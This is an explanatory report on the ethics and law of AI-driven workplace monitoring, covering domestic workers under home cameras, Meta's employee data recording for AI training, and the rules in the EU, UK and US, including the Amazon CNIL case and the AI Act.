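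Gelman and colleagues use the list to match monitoring tools with the harms they can cause. They link software that analyses behaviour for signs of bad intent to five harms: surveillance, aggregation, identification, exposure and intrusion. The list helps an employer notice a problem before buying a system, but it can't show how serious the problem is or whether stopping a thief would justify it.

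### Autonomy, dignity and the power to give orders

The objection from autonomy assumes that adults are entitled to govern their own conduct within the limits of the job. Someone who knows that every movement is recorded may start thinking about how she looks on camera instead of what the work needs. One nanny described this in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study of domestic workers in the United Kingdom: "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." She had lost some of that autonomy even if she did nothing wrong and the camera recorded her accurately.

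An employer can reply that all jobs limit autonomy and that wages partly compensate for this. A pilot, for example, can't choose an original way to land. The reply works well for tasks where a mistake could kill someone, but less well for soothing a baby, where the employer presumably hired the nanny for her judgement. The objection that monitoring limits autonomy also assumes that workers stay aware of the camera, and some forget about it.

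The objection from dignity doesn't depend on how workers react. If an employer hid a camera in a changing room, never shared the footage and was never found out, the workers would feel no distress and behave as usual, yet most people would say the employer had wronged them. If they are right, monitoring can be wrong without doing measurable harm. But dignity is a vague standard. It clearly rules out the changing-room camera and permits counting parcels, but reasonable people will disagree about a camera that tracks a driver's eyelids.

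The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more concerned with power than with information. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with penalties, so workplaces have governments too. The people they govern are owed a say, or at least a way to hold those in charge to account. Most American employers offer neither, and many can also punish workers for what they do outside work hours. Anderson calls this government "private" because those in charge treat their decisions as none of the workers' business.

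Anderson's argument is about employment in general, but monitoring makes it more pressing. If a warehouse bans chatting, a supervisor might catch two conversations a day, so workers have some freedom in practice that the rule denies them. A perfect monitoring system would catch every conversation, so the employer's power would grow without any change to the rules. Greater accuracy therefore strengthens this objection more than any of the others.

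Critics answer that workers can leave. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a customer has over a grocer, because the employer, like the customer, can only stop doing business with the other party. Tyler Cowen, an economist who responds to Anderson in the same book, adds that firms compete for staff and so have reason to treat them well. Anderson replies that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship even if its citizens are allowed to emigrate.

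The freedom to leave is worth more to some workers than to others. A software engineer with three job offers can use it to bargain, while someone whose visa depends on her employer hardly can. Even if Anderson is right, her argument doesn't rule out monitoring. By her reasoning, a camera would be acceptable if workers' representatives had approved it and could get it removed, but the same camera would be objectionable if the employer had imposed it.

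### What consent would have to look like

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open. If workers freely agreed to monitoring, most objections about privacy and autonomy would be much weaker. But many employers treat staying in the job as consent.

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) describe six focus groups with a total of 15 people about an imaginary product that would use workplace data to track and improve employees' wellbeing. The researchers judged consent by five conditions taken from feminist writing on sexual consent. It must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Participants saw many ways in which a worker could say yes but the consent would not meet these conditions, and the researchers call such consent "meaningless".

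The study is small and its product was hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does explain why a wellbeing tool is a hard case even though it sounds kind. Someone who refuses to join may look unwell or uncooperative, and someone who joins under pressure may give false answers that make the data useless for improving wellbeing.

The most obvious obstacle to consent is a worker's dependence on a wage. A person who has rent to pay may agree to almost anything, and European law distrusts employees' consent largely for this reason. But pressure alone doesn't make consent invalid. A patient's consent to surgery still counts even if she may die without it. The surgeon didn't create that threat, whereas an employer who says "accept the camera or lose your job" sets the penalty for refusal and could remove it. Intermex, the money-transfer company, imposed that penalty when it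 dismissed the employee who deleted its tracking app.

Vague notices are a separate problem that can affect even a well-paid worker with other offers. She can't tell from a contract that mentions "security systems" whether the cameras record sound, who can watch the recordings or when the employer will delete them. A longer notice may not help if workers don't have time to read it.

The hardest problem is that a notice can't describe inferences nobody has thought of yet. Suppose an office worker agrees to let software analyse when she sends messages, so that it can warn her about overwork. Two years later, a new model can predict from certain changes in this timing which employees are looking for another job. She agreed to the collection of these data, and nobody lied to her. But she can't have agreed to this inference, because neither she nor her employer knew it was possible.

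Defenders of monitoring can fairly answer that workers trade privacy for other things all the time. If one warehouse pays £14 an hour and has no cameras, and another pays £14.60 and has them, someone who works 37.5 hours a week earns £22.50 more at the second. If she chooses that job, an outsider who overrules her for her own good shows little respect for her autonomy. A driver may also want a camera in the cab because it could clear him after a crash.

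This reply is strong when there is a real trade. It is much weaker if the first warehouse installs cameras after she has started, leaves her pay at £14 and dismisses anyone who objects. She then gives up some privacy in return for the job she already had. A worker also can't trade away the privacy of other people, such as the children a nanny looks after or the customers a call-centre worker speaks to.

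### Nannies, carers and cleaners under home cameras

These obstacles combine in domestic work, because the workplace is somebody's home and may also be where the worker sleeps. He and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers, all of whom had used or worked around AI devices both in employers' homes and in their own. Some of the employers' cameras could detect movement or a crying baby, and workers feared that employers would use the alerts to judge how fast they responded.

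One worker was holding a crying baby when the camera turned to point at her. Another used to turn her back to the camera to send a text message. In one household, a worker noticed that a smart speaker still stored a previous employee's name, and wondered what it would keep about herself after she left. Consent seems hard to reverse in such a case, since quitting the job ended the recording but didn't remove the records.

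Contracts often mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", or didn't mention monitoring at all. The agencies that placed workers with families could have explained more, but one worker said her agency told her that privacy training wasn't part of its service. Another said many agencies charged 20% to 30% of the first month's salary and mostly took the employer's side.

Several participants felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored placement because they feared losing their job or visa, or being blacklisted by agencies. He and colleagues conclude that the participants' consent was "largely nominal". The most extreme account came from a nanny who described cameras in her bedroom in an earlier job. She said her employer had slapped a colleague after seeing on camera that the colleague was using her phone, and then demanded to check the phone. When the employer later wanted to see the nanny's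 phone, she handed it over at once. Handing it over was not consent, although the main wrong here was the violence, which the camera made easier.

The same interviews also support the case for monitoring. Many participants said that cameras could show how well they worked, improve care or settle disputes, such as when a child remembered an incident differently. One who worked for a government official in a house with over 20 cameras felt "100% secure". Some had also negotiated changes. One persuaded her employers to move a camera from the bedroom to the living room, but other employers refused similar requests because they put the security of the home first.

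The study relies on workers' reports. The researchers didn't interview employers or agencies, or inspect the devices, so some cameras may have inferred less than the workers feared. But the workers had no way to find out, which is itself a defect in their consent. Participants were more willing to accept cameras when employers had told them clearly what the cameras were for, and they objected most strongly to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. These are much the same distinctions that Nissenbaum draws.

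### Meta records its own staff

Meta's employees are far better paid than most nannies and better able to find other work. In April 2026 the company announced that it would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US staff. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

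Meta had an unusual purpose, which was to train AI agents to use computers as people do, for example to choose from dropdown menus. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them.

Staff asked whether they could refuse. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth answered, as quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. When they worried that the software could record their Gmail, he suggested not checking personal email at work. Both answers rest on the argument from ownership. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which probably made staff feel less free to object.

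The recording was broader than staff had first heard. In May the Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Meta acknowledged that the recording could also capture emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to US staff, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Those colleagues had no tracker on their own computers to switch off.

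One employee found, in an analysis that others replicated, that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data security software. According to NewsX, this gave the tool access to the web addresses people visited, whatever they copied and pasted, and the times their computers went to sleep. She warned that so much data could produce "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

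Meta scaled the programme back in June, after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption. A pause helps someone who needs to look up a medical bill. But the recording was still on by default, and employees needed permission for an exemption from the company that wanted their data.

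On 22 June Meta suspended the programme for a different reason. An employee had reported that everyone at the company could access the collected data, including private conversations and performance information, according to Paul and Singh of Reuters. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Meta hadn't said whether it had trained any models on the data.

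Better security would have prevented the exposure, and voluntary participation would answer the complaint about consent if refusing carried no penalty. Anyone who stayed in the programme under pressure could still object that Meta wanted them to produce training data on top of their usual work, for the same wage. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that AI models improve when they are exposed to skilled people at work (Quartz, 2026). He could add that employers normally own what their employees produce, and that experienced staff have always trained their successors. But a worker who writes a manual decides what to put in it, while software that records every click also captures habits and shortcuts she never chose to hand over.

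### When data collected for one purpose serve another

Meta said from the start that the recordings were for AI training, so using them that way wouldn't be function creep. If the employee's analysis is right, the function creep came earlier, when Meta gathered training material through access it had set up to protect company data. An employee who accepted security software when she joined hadn't agreed to help build an agent that might do her job. There is no evidence that Meta broke its promise and used the recordings to assess staff. But the exposed data included performance information, so only the company's own policy kept it from using the recordings that way.

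Function creep is tempting because reusing data that an employer has already paid to collect costs almost nothing. According to Gelman and colleagues, the British bank Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff worked at their desks, and later extended it to track individuals. Amazon's French warehouses had handheld scanners to keep track of goods, and also used them to measure how fast each person worked.

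On Nissenbaum's theory, reusing monitoring data is suspect because it changes who receives the data or on what terms. Reuse also undermines consent, since a worker who agrees to one purpose hasn't agreed to the next. But some reuse is good. If footage that a haulage firm keeps for training shows that its driver didn't cause a crash, he will want the firm to use it.

An employer could therefore ask workers for consent again whenever a new use of their data might count against them. That would have been practical at Barclays, where the change affected a whole group of staff and wasn't urgent. It won't work for a suspected theft, because a restaurant can't reasonably ask a waiter for permission to search the sales records for evidence of his own fraud. In that case, the employer's reasons for the search and the limits on it must be enough to justify it without consent.

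## What limits do European and British law set?

European and British law let employers monitor workers for a legitimate reason, as long as they tell workers about it and go no further than that reason requires. EU law also bans a few practices, including most emotion recognition at work. In one well-known case, the French regulator fined Amazon €32 million over its warehouse scanners, but a court later accepted the scanner measurements and cut the fine to €15 million. Some of the newest rules don't yet protect most workers, because the EU has postponed its main duties for workplace AI until December 2027 and most member states missed the December 2026 deadline for protecting people who work through apps.

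### Private life at work

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and its court in Strasbourg is not an EU court. Workers can't sue a private employer there, but they can complain that their country's courts failed to protect them.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer in charge of sales, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. It then showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of company equipment. The Romanian courts sided with the company. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his rights (*Monitoring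 of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

The judges accepted that employers may check whether people are working, but wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They also listed the factors that national courts must consider, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) sets out. As questions, they are:

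- Did the employer tell the worker clearly and in advance that it might monitor messages?
- How much did it monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- Did it have a legitimate reason, and an especially good one if it read what the messages said?
- Could it have achieved the same aim less intrusively?
- What happened to the worker, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim?
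- Did the worker have safeguards, above all against the employer reading messages without warning?

Most of these questions apply a proportionality test, under which an intrusion must suit a legitimate aim, be necessary for it and not be excessive in relation to it. The Romanian courts had failed to establish, among other things, whether the company had warned Bărbulescu in advance that it might read his messages.

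Employers don't always have to warn staff before monitoring them. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager had noticed stock disappearing, with losses of more than €24,000 in the worst month. The company put visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones over the tills. Within ten days it had film of staff stealing, and it dismissed 14 people. Five of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost by 14 votes to three.

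The judges applied the Bărbulescu factors to video. The losses were large, the company reasonably suspected several employees of working together, and the cameras filmed an area open to the public for only ten days. The judges added that "the slightest suspicion" of theft wouldn't justify hidden cameras, and that people can expect far more privacy in toilets and changing rooms. The judgment therefore gives little support to an employer that wants to film cashiers secretly all year in case one steals.

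### When the GDPR allows monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any digital record about an identifiable worker, whether or not the employer uses AI. An employer needs one of six legal bases to keep such a record. A haulage firm that records driving hours can cite its legal obligation to do so. For most other monitoring, employers rely on their legitimate interests, such as preventing theft, and must show that the worker's rights don't outweigh those interests.

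Consent is rarely a valid legal basis for monitoring workers. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, and the EU's data protection regulators said in 2020 that most employers can't rely on it because workers may fear the consequences of refusing. As an exception, they described a film crew shooting in part of an office, where staff can validly consent to being filmed if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Few monitoring systems give workers that kind of choice.

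Even with a valid legal basis, an employer may collect only the personal data needed for its stated purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. The GDPR also restricts function creep, the reuse of data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Stricter rules cover data about health and trade union membership, as well as biometric data, such as face or fingerprint measurements, used to identify people.

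Employers must carry out an impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for workers. This is a written analysis of why they need the data, what could go wrong and how they will reduce the danger. They must ask for workers' views "where appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion over whether to consult workers at all.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as dismissal. An employer can't escape the rule by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts was automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning,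 a driver's safety score might count as an automated decision if managers nearly always act on it.

The GDPR also lets countries add their own rules for employment. In Italy, for example, employers usually need an agreement with workers' representatives or a permit from the labour inspectorate before installing cameras or other equipment that can monitor staff remotely. But those rules must add protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a rule for teachers in the German state of Hesse wouldn't qualify if it merely repeated the GDPR.

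The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of digital law. In June 2026 disagreement among member states delayed a vote on the proposal, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Amazon's scanners in France

The Amazon case shows how hard these general principles are to apply. Amazon's French warehouse workers scan items with a handheld device as they store, pick and pack them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the scanners fed 43 quality indicators, and supervisors could see the time of each scan, a worker's latest error and how many items the worker had scanned in the past hour.

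The French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected Amazon in November 2019 and fined it €32 million in December 2023. It objected to three indicators in particular. According to *Employee monitoring* by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, CNIL considered this monitoring excessive for Amazon's aims, so legitimate interest couldn't justify it. CNIL worried that workers might have to account for every short interruption. It also thought Amazon already had enough other data to run its warehouses.

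Amazon replied that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. It nevertheless promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time limit from ten minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reports. It also appealed, and in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed CNIL on all three indicators:

| What Amazon did | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
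|---|---|---|
| Flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart when a worker stored items | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagged a scanner that was idle for more than ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Recorded shorter interruptions, of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Kept all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* describes the court's reasons. The speed indicator flagged suspiciously fast scans, which might mean an item was in the wrong place, so it didn't push anyone to work faster. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and didn't affect legally required breaks. The court understood the third indicator to cover only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

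But Amazon couldn't show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days to plan work, advise staff and evaluate them. The court called this serious negligence. It set the new fine at €15 million, a figure confirmed by *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's highest administrative courts. Amazon hadn't disputed several other breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and poorly securing its video system.

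The threshold an employer chooses can therefore determine both whether a measure is lawful and who looks lazy. Under Amazon's ten-minute limit, Ana's and Ben's pauses in the packing example would not have counted as idle time, and neither, narrowly, would Chloe's ten-minute phone call. A much stricter timer might still be illegal. In December 2024 CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for software that treated as little as three minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity, took regular screenshots and could lead to pay deductions. The company also filmed its staff constantly, with sound.

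The law professors Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or put workers under too much pressure. Under the GDPR, the French judges could ask whether Amazon needed its data, but not whether its warehouses demanded too much work.

### The AI Act bans some tools and regulates others

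Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The lawmakers cited doubts about whether such systems work, which scientists still dispute. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a person's typing rhythm. The Commission explained in its 2025 guidelines that the ban doesn't cover software that infers a mood from the words in an email. Burger King's assistant could therefore count how often a cashier says "thank you" without breaking the ban, but if it inferred from her voice whether she was cheerful, it would probably be illegal in the EU.

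The AI Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, and it gives systems that detect tired pilots and drivers as an example of what it doesn't ban. So the Act allows a camera that watches a driver's eyelids, though the GDPR still applies. The Commission reads the safety exception strictly and says employers can't use it to monitor general stress levels or look for burnout, even if they want to help.

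Other AI is "high-risk" if employers use it to monitor or evaluate workers, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Developers will have to test its accuracy, manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign that oversight to competent people, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before they start using it. In most cases, developers will check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

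These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*; European Outdoor Group, *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*). They also added to the list of banned practices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

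Even then, the Act won't cover every algorithm that manages people. A fixed rule that docks pay for a late card swipe isn't AI under the Act, though the worker loses the same pay as if an AI system had docked it.

### People who work through apps

The strictest EU rules on algorithmic management protect couriers, drivers and others who get their work from digital platforms. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, platforms may not use automated systems to:

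- process data about workers' emotional or psychological state
- process data about their private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives
- collect data when they aren't working or offering to work
- predict whether they will exercise a fundamental right, for example by joining a union
- infer sensitive facts such as their ethnicity, migration status, health or religion
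- identify them by searching a database of faces or other biometric data

A platform can still ask a courier for a selfie and compare it with the photo she provided earlier, if it complies with the GDPR. A human must decide whether to suspend or close her account, and the platform must give her written reasons. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. These protections apply to self-employed people too, which matters because many platforms don't treat their workers as employees.

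The directive's ban on emotional data goes further than the AI Act because it isn't limited to biometric data and has no safety exception. A platform that used software to find signs of frustration in a courier's messages would break the directive even if it didn't break the AI Act.

A directive generally binds companies only once each country has written it into national law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. All but four of the 27 member states missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed with the report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

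A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, and reported that about half of the others were debating bills. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most of them will have to wait. In Germany, the upper house of parliament had to urge the government to present a draft, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). The Commission has asked governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and countries that don't comply risk fines.

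Ordinary employees have no equivalent law, so a warehouse worker may face the same automatic scores as a courier without the directive's protection. The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in a proposed Quality Jobs Act. On 30 November Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible for it, hoped to present the proposal in early December. They think employers should have to assess the risks of these systems and answer for any software they buy, workers should be able to have an independent person review a decision, and intrusive surveillance should be illegal. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, which could take years.

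### What German works councils can block

In Germany, workers' representatives can stop an employer from introducing a monitoring system without their agreement. Staff can elect a works council, a body separate from a trade union, in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The Works Constitution Act gives the council an equal say over technical equipment "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance. The courts have long read this to include any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An office program that logs who edited a document can therefore need the council's agreement.

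If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from each side decides, so the council can't block a system indefinitely. But an employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision risks a court order to stop. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

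The right doesn't cover every use of AI. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company didn't need the council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company couldn't see what they typed or when, so it had no means of monitoring them.

A works council also can't waive workers' privacy rights. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down a system at an insurance company that continuously recorded how much work each claims handler did, even though a conciliation board had approved it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR.

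German courts don't always side with workers, however. In 2023 an administrative court in Hanover overturned a regulator's order barring Amazon from continuously collecting performance data at its warehouse in Winsen. Works councils' rights also don't protect workers who haven't elected a council, and only a minority of German workplaces have one.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law after it left the EU, and the main duties are still similar, but its rules on automated decisions are now looser. EU law prohibits significant decisions made by a computer alone, with a few exceptions. British law now generally allows them if the employer provides safeguards, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. According to the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), people must get information about the decision and be able to respond to it, ask for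 human intervention and challenge the result. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO tells employers to choose the least intrusive method, explain it to workers in plain language and carry out an impact assessment for any high-risk monitoring. It warns that people expect more privacy at home than in the office, and that secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances. Like the EU's regulators, it says consent is usually the wrong legal basis.

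The ICO applied the same reasoning to Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres. The company and its partner organisations had used facial recognition and fingerprint scanners to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. In February 2024 the ICO ordered them to stop and to delete any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

An employer may record when people arrive, since it pays them by the hour. But Serco hadn't shown why it needed to scan their faces when an ID card or key fob could record attendance. It also hadn't offered staff a clear alternative, so they had to hand over their biometric data to get paid. The case illustrates the necessity requirement, because the system could be illegal even though its aim was legitimate and even if it never misidentified anyone.

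The governing Labour Party had promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate with workers' representatives before introducing surveillance technology. From July to September 2026 the government asked for opinions on three ways to act:

| Option | What would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice | Tribunals could raise compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored the code | A worker would first have to win another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
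| Legal duty to consult and negotiate | Employers would have to talk to unions or elected representatives and aim for agreement | It could burden small firms, and frequent software updates would make it hard to know when to consult |
| Guidance | Employers would get practical advice | They could ignore it |

Under the code, a worker dismissed because of unexplained keystroke data might have her award raised from £12,000 to £15,000. But someone who kept her job and objected to the software could not bring a claim based on the code alone. Self-employed contractors and some other workers, including many in app-based jobs, would benefit less because they can't claim unfair dismissal. The duty to negotiate is the stronger option because it would apply before the employer installed anything, though the employer could still go ahead if the talks failed.

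The government expressed no preference and left open the possibility of doing nothing. The British Retail Consortium, an employers' group, says in *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* that the government had originally planned to present the code as its lead proposal. That would have been a retreat from Labour's promise. The Communication Workers Union responded that monitoring damages workers' health and trust and costs employers money through sickness and staff turnover, giving examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial firms (CWU, 2026). On 3 December the government was still considering what to do, Hodge (2026) reported in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*. Any new rules would not apply in Northern Ireland.

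### Where enforcement is thin

Large fines for monitoring workers are rare. Amazon's reduced fine is the 37th largest of the 3,050 GDPR fines, across all industries, listed in the Enforcement Tracker database. One of the few larger fines for spying on staff was the €35.3 million that the Hamburg regulator imposed in 2020 on the clothing retailer H&M, whose managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The ICO ordered Serco to change its practices but didn't fine it.

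Enforcement is also slow. Six years passed between CNIL's first inspection of Amazon and the final judgment. A company can replace its monitoring software several times in that period, and a worker who objected to the original system may leave the job long before learning whether it was legal.

The GDPR gives workers a right to know what their employer records, yet many of the EU workers whom Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed didn't report being told. Many employers probably don't explain their systems properly, although some of these workers may not have been monitored and others may have forgotten a notice. Workers can't complain about a system they don't know exists, and those who do know may be reluctant to report an employer they depend on for their wages.

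Limits on what software infers about workers are particularly hard to enforce. A worker can see a camera, but not whether its software checks for helmets or rates her mood. To find out, a regulator or works council has to examine the system's settings and records. The AI Act's documentation and logging duties should make that easier, but they won't apply to employment systems until December 2027.

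## What limits apply in the United States, Canada and Australia?

American federal law lets private employers monitor most of what workers do on company equipment, often without telling them. Some states set their own limits. On 30 September 2026, California enacted four laws on AI and surveillance at work, after lawmakers had removed many of the restrictions originally proposed. The Canadian province of Ontario requires larger employers to describe their monitoring in writing but doesn't restrict it. The Australian state of New South Wales bans most secret monitoring and treats badly designed software as a danger to workers' health.

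### Why US federal law permits most monitoring

The United States has no general privacy law for private-sector workers. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches binds only the government, so it protects a city's clerks but not a bank's. The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which makes it illegal to intercept other people's calls and messages or to access stored ones without authority. Three exceptions allow employers to do much of what the act otherwise forbids:

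- **Consent.** Interception is legal if one person in the conversation has agreed to it. Employers usually get workers' agreement through a staff handbook or a notice at login.
- **Business use.** An employer may listen to calls on its telephone equipment in the ordinary course of business.
- **Providing the service.** A company that runs its own email system may read the messages stored there.

The exceptions don't cover everything. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a supervisor listened in while a friend asked a saleswoman about her job interview with another firm. The saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, but a federal appeals court, applying an older version of the same rules, held that her consent to that monitoring didn't extend to personal calls. The employer could listen only long enough to find out that the call was personal. Software that transcribes every call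 in full could easily exceed that limit.

A larger gap is that the act protects only communications. A silent camera, a GPS tracker and a scanner that times a packer don't intercept a conversation, so the act doesn't restrict them. Other federal laws help in particular cases. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers require medical examinations of current staff only for job-related reasons, and a compulsory heart sensor might count as a medical examination.

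The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give workers the impression that they are spying. A manager may happen to see staff meeting in the car park, but starting to film them without a good reason is probably unlawful. The act does not cover supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers or independent contractors. It also rarely helps a worker who objects only to being timed by a camera.

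In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a stronger reading of the act in Memorandum GC 23-02. She wanted the board to presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring as a whole would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer would then have had to show a business need that outweighed workers' rights. The board never adopted the proposal, and Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memorandum in February 2025.

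The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a second document, Circular 2024-06, in May 2025. The circular had explained that when employers buy scores or dossiers about workers from outside companies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act could require them to get a worker's permission, show her the report before punishing her for it and let her dispute mistakes. Neither withdrawal changed a statute, so a court could still accept the same arguments, but workers can no longer cite the agencies' documents to support them.

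### Notice in three states, biometric consent in Illinois

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring:

| State | Since | What the notice covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1998 | Most monitoring on the employer's premises, including cameras | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |
| Delaware | 2001 | Telephone, email and internet use | $100 per violation |
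| New York | 2022 | Telephone, email and internet use | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |

These laws make monitoring less secret but barely limit its extent. A New York employer that has told new staff it may record their internet use can record all of it. New York's notice doesn't have to mention a camera that records no sound, and Connecticut's might not cover a camera in a van on the road.

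The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 goes further because workers can enforce it themselves. Before an employer collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, it must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and get a written release. Truck drivers have used the act to sue companies that make cab cameras, including Samsara. But employers can make signing the release a condition of employment, so the act does more to inform workers than to give them a choice.

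Under the Illinois law, damages are $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. In a 2023 case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation. The company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint for 250 days would have made 500 scans, so damages could reach $500,000 even if the employer was only careless.

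In August 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same biometric data by the same method, so the same worker could now get $1,000. The change removed a penalty that was far out of proportion to the harm. Large employers still have reason to comply, since 9,500 such claims would total $9.5 million.

### California's privacy rules for employees

California already gave workers more protection than most states. Its constitution includes a right to privacy, and recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of all participants. Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has also applied to employees of larger businesses, who can ask what data their employer holds about them, have mistakes corrected, and in some cases have data deleted.

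The act suits customers better than workers, because a shopper who dislikes a store's data policy can go elsewhere, while an employee would have to quit. The digital rights group Oakland Privacy made this point to the state legislature and added that the act does not cover public employers and small companies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026).

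Regulations under the act will also cover automated decisions from January 2027. Covered businesses will have to tell workers before using software that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. Workers will be able to opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person instead.

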